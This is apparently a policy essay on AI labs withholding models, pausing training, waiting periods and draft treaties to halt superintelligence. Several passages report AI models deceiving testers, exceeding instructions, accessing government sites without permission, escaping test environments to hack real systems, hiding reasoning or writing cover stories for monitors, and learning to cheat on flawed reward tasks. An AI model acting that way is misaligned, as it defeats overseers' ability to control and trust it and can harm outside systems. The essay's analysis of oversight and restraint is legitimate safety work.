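OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and paused the training of its most advanced models. The following week, on September 28, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

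Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), she gave evidence that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived people more readily than its predecessors, and was more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do to complete a task. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

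People want an AI agent to keep working after an error message, but an agent that never gives up may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. OpenAI was therefore trying to reduce a fault closely related to the persistence it hoped to sell.

Of the models withheld in 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to fitting the argument for restraint. OpenAI held it back because it did not reliably follow instructions, whereas Anthropic had held back Mythos because of what criminals might do with an obedient model. The tests also worked, at least in the sense that GPT-6.1 Astra failed them and OpenAI acted on the result.

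OpenAI never said it had solved the underlying problem before it moved on to the next version. On November 17, seven weeks after the decision, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that version with sections on one kind of deception and on the company's internal use of the model. OpenAI recommends the new Astra for its customers' "hardest projects" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

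In seven weeks, OpenAI may have corrected the faults, or it may have trained a model that no longer shows them on the tests that revealed them in its predecessor. Outsiders cannot easily tell which.

Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for a good decision, but objects that a private company should not be deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection would be stronger against a developer without rivals. Customers and employees who distrust OpenAI's judgment can go to another company, and outsiders can compare its claims with other companies' models.

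### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30 Amodei disclosed a broader restriction. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of all new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These programs check what users ask a model and what it answers, and block exchanges that look like misuse, such as attempts to write malicious software. Anthropic had found that its classifiers did not yet meet the standard needed for more capable models.

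He gave no end date for this pause. Many headlines mention six weeks, but that is a separate delay in training the next model. The pause ends when the classifiers are good enough, which Anthropic can measure by trying to get forbidden answers past them. The molecular biologists of 1975 likewise went back to work once they had better containment.

Classifiers mainly protect against customers who try to misuse a model. They do much less to stop a model from deceiving an honest customer or exceeding its instructions on an ordinary task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests. Anthropic could improve its classifiers enough to lift the pause without learning anything more about alignment.

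Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such decisions. He calls this the "Race to the Top". For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI also began withholding models in 2026, but it was already preparing its limited release when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so it may have been responding to the same problem rather than copying Anthropic. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also leads the race to build superintelligence and so speeds up its rivals, when it could set a good example from second place.

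### What withholding leaves exposed

A company can still use a model it withholds from the public. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for work such as coding, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so it was not withholding Model 2 because of any particular danger. In the same report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and noted signs that models were speeding up automated research.

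Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes more than half of the code at major AI companies. A model confined to the company therefore works on the company's own systems, including some that its engineers use to build and monitor the next model. A misaligned model could do more damage there than in a customer's spreadsheet. For this reason, the most relevant restriction Amodei reported on November 30 may be Anthropic's delay of one frontier model's full internal deployment, which received little attention. Anthropic limited the model's use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

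Withholding a model does little to prevent the theft of its weights. A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, so the number of copies is much the same whether or not the model is on sale. Misuse classifiers do not help either, because they are separate programs, and a thief could run the stolen weights without them. If a company explains publicly why a model is too dangerous to release, thieves also learn which one to steal. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal.

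A model can also cause harm during testing, before a company decides whether to withhold it. To learn whether the model is safe to release, the company has to run it on realistic tasks, which give it opportunities to act. CyberScoop reported that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

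*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

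The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, and some wanted the best models to stay inside the companies permanently and outsiders to benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. Others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

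Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies' disclosures support much of what the sources said, including that unreleased models had attacked outside systems.

Keeping its best models internal permanently would suit a developer without rivals, because no competitor could win its customers by releasing a better one. It would also leave one organisation with abilities that nobody else has. Mills notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, came from an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians could check that proof without access to the model, but outside researchers would need access to check whether the model was aligned, and the developer would decide how much to give them. Anthropic has voluntarily given some outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

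### Withholding autonomy

The models were able to attack outside systems because they could act without a person approving each action. A developer can go further than withholding release by not letting its most capable systems act without such approval, even internally.

Aguirre's "tool AI" would be a step in this direction. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, set out the idea in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. People combine autonomy, generality and capability, and he thinks an AI with a high degree of all three could replace people and escape their control. A tool AI may have a high degree of one or two, but not all three.

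This would still allow many kinds of AI. A program that predicts protein shapes would be allowed to be far better at it than any biologist, because it does only one thing and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot could answer difficult questions about anything, provided that it leaves the acting to people. Aguirre expects such tools to provide much of what people want from AI, including new medicines, so a society that stopped there would still make progress.

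Aguirre's rule would have prevented much of what went wrong in 2026, including the attacks during tests. Persistence like GPT-6.1 Astra's also matters less in a system that stops after each answer. The rule does less to prevent misuse, because it would allow a narrow tool that finds software flaws, which would be as useful to a thief as to the company that wrote the software.

Carlsmith expects the sacrifice to be greater than that, and one reason to agree is that a general, capable chatbot is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone with access to one can write a small program that carries out each of its suggestions, reports the result back and asks what to do next. The developer sees only a series of questions. To prevent the forbidden combination, the developer would have to detect such programs or make the chatbot less capable, and either would sacrifice some of the tool's legitimate uses.

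The products that companies were selling in 2026 also suggest that holding back would mean giving up a lot. OpenAI's main hope for GPT-6.1 Astra was that it would need less help from people, and Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 as an agent as well as for writing code. A developer without rivals could give up agents more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, since no competitor would offer them to its customers, though those customers would still know what they were missing.

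A developer that relies on AI systems for alignment research would also lose time, because research is long, open-ended work, and a person who must approve every step soon limits its pace. With a starting risk of 50%, Carlsmith's death rate and k = 0.25, the simplified version of Bostrom's model gave a wait of about 11 years. If giving up autonomous AI researchers halved k, the wait would grow to about 17 years. The developer would be safer in each year of the wait, but would have to keep the arrangement going for six more years.

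Aguirre's rule offers a partial solution because it allows a system to be autonomous and general as long as it is not too capable. A developer could let weaker models do research on their own and use the strongest ones only to answer questions. But the models that attacked outside systems in 2026 fell far short of superintelligence, so a cautious developer would have to set the capability limit for autonomous models below the level of those that companies already use as agents.

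## Anthropic's slowdown of autumn 2026

A company that withholds a finished model must still guard it against theft and monitor how it behaves in internal use, problems the company would avoid by not training the model. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in November 2026, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had paused some of its training in September, but only after its agents had exceeded their instructions. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it the clearest case of a leading developer choosing to slow its own scaling.

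### From a petition to a delay

In July, employees of AI companies signed a petition titled Pacing the Frontier. They wanted the means to slow AI development later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz collected some of their explanations in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than that of summer 2026. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, though he warned that his numbers change from day to day. He wanted to use a slowdown to build better tools for looking inside models, train independent auditors and automate alignment research.

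As details of the Hugging Face incident came out, some people wanted more than preparation. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody at a leading company should be working on capabilities at all. He said the companies don't face a prisoner's dilemma, because each one that stops makes it easier for the others to stop. This is close to Carlsmith's stag hunt. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving yet, but he was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

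In September, Amodei called for slowing down. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders would confirm this. Each leading company would give evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for others.

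On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

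Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reprints a TechCrunch story, lists what Anthropic planned to do during the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved from the teams that train and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company would look for weaknesses in its own systems, build tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replace outside software with its own. It would also clean up its pretraining data and the practice tasks that reward a model for good results, to improve alignment. Faulty tasks do lasting damage because a model that can earn the reward by cheating learns to cheat.

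Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen the period substantially.

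The delay gives Anthropic's staff time before the new model exists, while the waiting period gives them time with the finished model, when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest. The waiting period leaves Anthropic to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. Cleaner practice tasks, for example, might make a model both more honest and better at programming.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

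One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this inside Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October by interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models' performance, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

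The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

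METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. A developer whose research speeds up this way has less time for safety work between capability levels, even if it never hurries. If a step that used to take a year now takes six months, a six-week delay recovers only six of the 26 lost weeks.

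METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other AI developers. A developer without rivals would not have this reason for secrecy, so outsiders could check its claims much more easily if it let them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer that relies on such thresholds to know when to stop can pass one and not learn about it until months later.

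### What the scaling policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In 2023 the company promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that promise in a letter to Amodei in August 2026. In the letter he also called on OpenAI and Meta to keep similar promises, and asked all three companies to stop.

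By then, the third version of the policy, from 2026, had changed the promise by tying the duty to hold back to the company's lead. If Anthropic has a lead and cannot show that its next step is safe, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop on its own if it has no lead, or if it loses its lead before then.

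For example, suppose Anthropic is ten weeks ahead and finds that its newest model deceives its testers in a way that nobody knows how to fix. The policy requires it to spend up to ten weeks looking for a solution. If a competitor has a comparable model in the eleventh week, Anthropic may go ahead even if it understands the deception no better than before. Because American leads are so short, the policy can rarely require a wait of more than a few months.

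Under the same rule, a developer without rivals would have to wait until it had the strong argument, however long that took, because its lead would never run out. This is almost exactly the argument for safety by waiting, written as company policy. The weak point would be the word "strong", because the developer would judge its own argument and have a clear commercial incentive to find it convincing.

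### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time. He now wants more time for research and for public debate about how people should use AI. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and expects that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

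The simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how optimistic this is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15% to 25%. If the risk is 20% and k is 0.25, two years of waiting lowers it to about 12%. To reach 2% in that time, researchers would have to remove about 68% of the remaining risk every year. Bostrom assumed a rate that high only for the first 3.6 months after the dangerous system exists.

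The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, doubts such a rate is realistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that making the risk very small will take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks they need, so he concludes the United States probably has to reach an international agreement.

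### How much time the steps buy

The group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues. Its researchers can keep testing new methods in small experiments and use what they learn in the large training run when it starts. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this smaller-scale work will make up some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. In the terms of the argument for waiting, the delay builds up a small overhang.

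Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and the two judgments are compatible. A company that is three months ahead loses half its market lead if it releases its next model six weeks late. But when AI becomes able to do dangerous things depends on research across the whole company, and most of that research continues.

The 14-day wait may matter more, because Anthropic would apply it to each new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the AI Futures Project's latest model to forecast when superintelligence would arrive. The table shows how much later each milestone comes if companies observe a waiting period throughout.

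| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay is still longer than a single wait, because slightly worse AI researchers take longer to produce the next model, which delays its successor in turn. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and that those for longer waits assume companies apply the rule to every small improvement from January 2027.

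None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei said would help. Gould and Bostock directly criticize him for this. Even the 60-day wait he proposes writing into law would add only about a third of a year.

Besides waiting periods, Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. An agency that used this power firmly could impose a much longer delay. Lifland supports giving governments the power, but expects them to face disputed judgment calls that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

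### Critics who want more

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days if no progress happened during them, which he granted for the sake of argument. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is lower partly because they don't make that assumption.

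Häggström's moral objection doesn't depend on the number of days. Amodei would like longer waits but will not adopt them unless competitors do too. Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Christiano, whose work gave the alignment tax its name, has also moved towards stopping. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted after METR's report that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

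Amodei maintains that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable". The commenter who reported Amodei's risk estimates defended him with a calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when only its competitors do, then Anthropic would make the world's prospects worse by stopping alone. Irving and Häggström would dispute the 60%, because they expect a company that stops to make it easier for others to stop. If enough competitors followed Anthropic's example, stopping would be the better choice.

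The calculation no longer holds if there are no rivals. The developer would compare an 80% chance of success now with its chance after waiting. With a 20% risk and k = 0.25, the best wait in the simplified model is about three years using Bostrom's death rate and nearly eight using Carlsmith's. Even at the much faster rate that would cut the risk to 2% in two years, the best wait is two to three years. Someone who accepted all of Amodei's premises except that there are rivals would have reason to wait far longer than six weeks.

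### Critics who suspect the motive

Others doubt that Anthropic is holding back. The company had already called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially for its stock market listing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while Anthropic keeps racing to build it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

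The November delay raised the same suspicion. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The staff transfers are also a real sacrifice, since the people who moved had been working on the next models. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the pause is real, though METR's experience in November shows that Anthropic might not let them publish the evidence.

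Anthropic would benefit if its proposals became law, whether or not it is sincere. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. If every company has to wait 60 to 90 days, the leader stays in front. This does not make the rule bad, since a leader that expected to lose its place would be less likely to support it.

### Pressures that do not come from rivals

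Shareholders were the newest source of pressure. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on November 19, and its shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the delay (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9% to $106.45. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a threat, but the rise is poor evidence of how they would react to a wait of several years with no date for the next model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but its shareholders can still sell.

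A developer without rivals would probably have more patient shareholders, since no competitor could take its customers. But investors who paid for growth would still expect it, and they would know the company was choosing to forgo it.

Contracts for computing power are harder to put off. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that Anthropic had committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from it. A company owes this money whether or not it trains a new model. It can use the chips to serve existing customers, which would help pay for a wait, or to study existing models, which would make use of the wait. But if the chips keep arriving while the company holds back, the overhang grows, and so does the temptation to start the large training run.

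Under the November measures, customers kept every model they already had, and the 14-day rule restricts only Anthropic's own research. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how customers would react to a long halt. If a developer had no rivals, its customers could not leave for a better model, but hospitals, software companies and governments that had planned around steady improvement would press it to resume.

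Employees push both for and against restraint. Many at the leading companies signed the July petition, and some want to stop training altogether, so in 2026 staff were among the stronger forces for restraint. But people who specialize in building larger models will not wait forever, and many of them own shares. If the developer loses them during a long halt, it may also lose the knowledge it would need to resume safely.

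*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that this kind of decay would affect the whole field. It attributes recent progress to steadily improving chips and to a surge of investment that depends on momentum. It argues that a pause would probably break the momentum and bring on an AI winter, a period when money and progress dry up. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, so development should go ahead now. A developer that accepted this argument would refuse even a short pause, with or without rivals. But some of the investment probably comes from the fear of losing the race, and a developer without rivals would already be working without that money. If its own revenue could pay for research during the wait, a loss of outside enthusiasm would matter less.

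Amodei's belief in AI's benefits is the pressure least likely to fade. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still wants a slower pace, so this belief does not rule out restraint. But it makes each further year of waiting harder to justify, especially when the next model looks able to produce the cures. A developer without rivals would feel this pressure as strongly as any other.

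## Draft agreements to halt superintelligence

Amodei won't adopt longer waits unless competitors do, and Anthropic's scaling policy lets the company proceed once it loses its lead. Governments could remove both obstacles by agreeing that nobody may build the next system. The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. It contains 15 treaty articles and the reasons for each.

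They argue that one country gains little by stopping alone. If the United States paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Their draft therefore has the two countries lead a coalition that includes as many states as possible and acts against anyone else who tries to build superintelligence. Under this plan every developer stops, so each can wait without fear of being overtaken, as long as the agreement holds.

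### Limits on training

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated as FLOP, that computers perform while training a model.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
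| Above 10^23 FLOP, to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they propose limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10^26, at least a hundred times the limit.

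People could keep using the models they already had. The coalition couldn't stop the use of many of these models, because anyone can download their weights, but it could stop large-scale further training. Exemptions would allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### Finding and watching the chips

The coalition has to know where the chips are to enforce a limit on training. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

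Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 would be quite hard to find. Investigators would also have sales records, and new chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

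Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model, so connecting them with slow cables would let owners run models but not train large ones. If inspectors could not be confident about what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

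The draft puts few controls on the use of existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, published 15 months later, makes that assumption hard to defend. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. So if a model can automate AI research, inspectors have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

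Deleting the model would not solve this. The weights of the largest downloadable models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Even a government that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival. A halt that began now might therefore require guarding dangerous models indefinitely, whereas one that began in 2025 could have focused on preventing their creation.

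### Who decides and who enforces

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could block a change to the treaty, so a new president or sudden enthusiasm for AI in one of them would not be enough to loosen the limits.

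The same rule weakens enforcement against the two most important members. A surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so under the draft either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to also rely on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them.

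The draft lists responses to violations, starting with sanctions, then sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified strike. The commentary cites the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither precedent shows how anyone would enforce the treaty against the United States or China, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

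A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its AI chips before leaving and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. A government prepared to break the treaty would have little reason to honour those terms. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as a switch in each country's data centres that lets the other country shut them down permanently.

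### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Its members would meet every three years to review it, and Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over several years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
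- a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, they write, but it might not be enough. Barnett and Scher (2025) had already warned in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the necessary research could take decades.

The required record of success gives researchers a goal, but under the treaty they would build that record on models no more capable than those that existed when the halt began. It would not show that their methods work on a stronger system. Someone would eventually have to train one, which is why the last condition matters. The treaty would have to end by allowing a single project to train a more capable system than anyone else may.

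### One authorised developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose creating such a project at the outset. An international laboratory would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would prohibit all training runs above a set size anywhere else. The suggested limit was 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that MIRI later chose.

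MAGIC would be a developer without rivals, created by law. Its scientists would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to build systems that are equally capable but provably safe. They would move slowly to more capable systems if they succeeded, but would stop building and wait for new evidence if they could not prove a system safe. This proposal comes as close as any to the argument for safety by waiting. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would let development resume once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

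While it waited, the laboratory could study existing models and try designs that are easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members would share the results, which would give poorer countries a reason to join. Scientists elsewhere could also work on alignment, perhaps with computing power the laboratory lent them.

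A monopoly removes a developer's pressure to hurry, but it does not make an unaligned model safe to run. The developer still couldn't safely connect its most advanced systems to the internet or publish everything it learned. It also couldn't safely give its members copies of advanced models, because each copy would be another chance for theft. Even inside the laboratory, a capable model could cause the problems that Anthropic and OpenAI had with theirs in 2026.

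Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret, since 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy, which weakens the example. They also admit that one secretive laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. Each additional laboratory would bring new ideas but also give spies another target.

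The monopoly would also be politically difficult. MAGIC's members would have to forgo their own advanced AI programmes, which is easier for countries that have none. The United States would have to give up its lead, as it would have done with the atomic bomb under the Baruch Plan. China, which is behind, might suspect that the laboratory's first scientists and methods would be mostly American.

### Catching up with a frozen frontier

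Neither a treaty nor a monopoly stops algorithmic progress by itself. Suppose the leading developer stops scaling, and suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for any given capability every h months. After t months, someone needs only a fraction 2^(−t/h) of the original computing power to match the leader's best model. A covert project with a fraction f of the leader's computing power therefore catches up when 2^(−t/h) equals f, which happens after

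t = h · log2(1/f)

months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated h at about 8 months, using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power needs 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months, which is 2.2 years. A project with 1% needs 4.4 years. Cutting a rival's computing power by another factor of ten buys only another 2.2 years, because the formula depends on the logarithm of f.

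The project may also acquire more chips while it works. If it doubles its computing power every 24 months and h is 8, the two trends together have the same effect as an h of 6, and the project with 10% catches up in 1.7 years.

The estimate of 8 months is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and more recent estimates are mostly faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, which corresponds to an h of 12 months down to less than 5. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, or an h of 3.6 months. It puts 80% probability on a range from 2 to 50, and its writer acknowledges that these numbers are rough.

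MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something closer to what a covert project would do. It tracks how quickly later developers matched the first model to reach each level of capability while using less computing power. For models from 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold each year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. In the comments, a critic argued that a few models trained very wastefully had inflated the figures. Without two of them, the higher estimate fell to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but his own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold reduction.

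The table shows how long other projects would be unable to match the leader's frozen model. The last column is for a project that trains with 10^22 FLOP when the leader used 10^26.

| Assumption | Halving time | Project with 10% | Project with 1% | Project with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research slows to a third of the pace Ho and colleagues found | 24 months | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |
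| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| Twice that pace | 4 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| MIRI, for catching up | 2.8 months | 9 months | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

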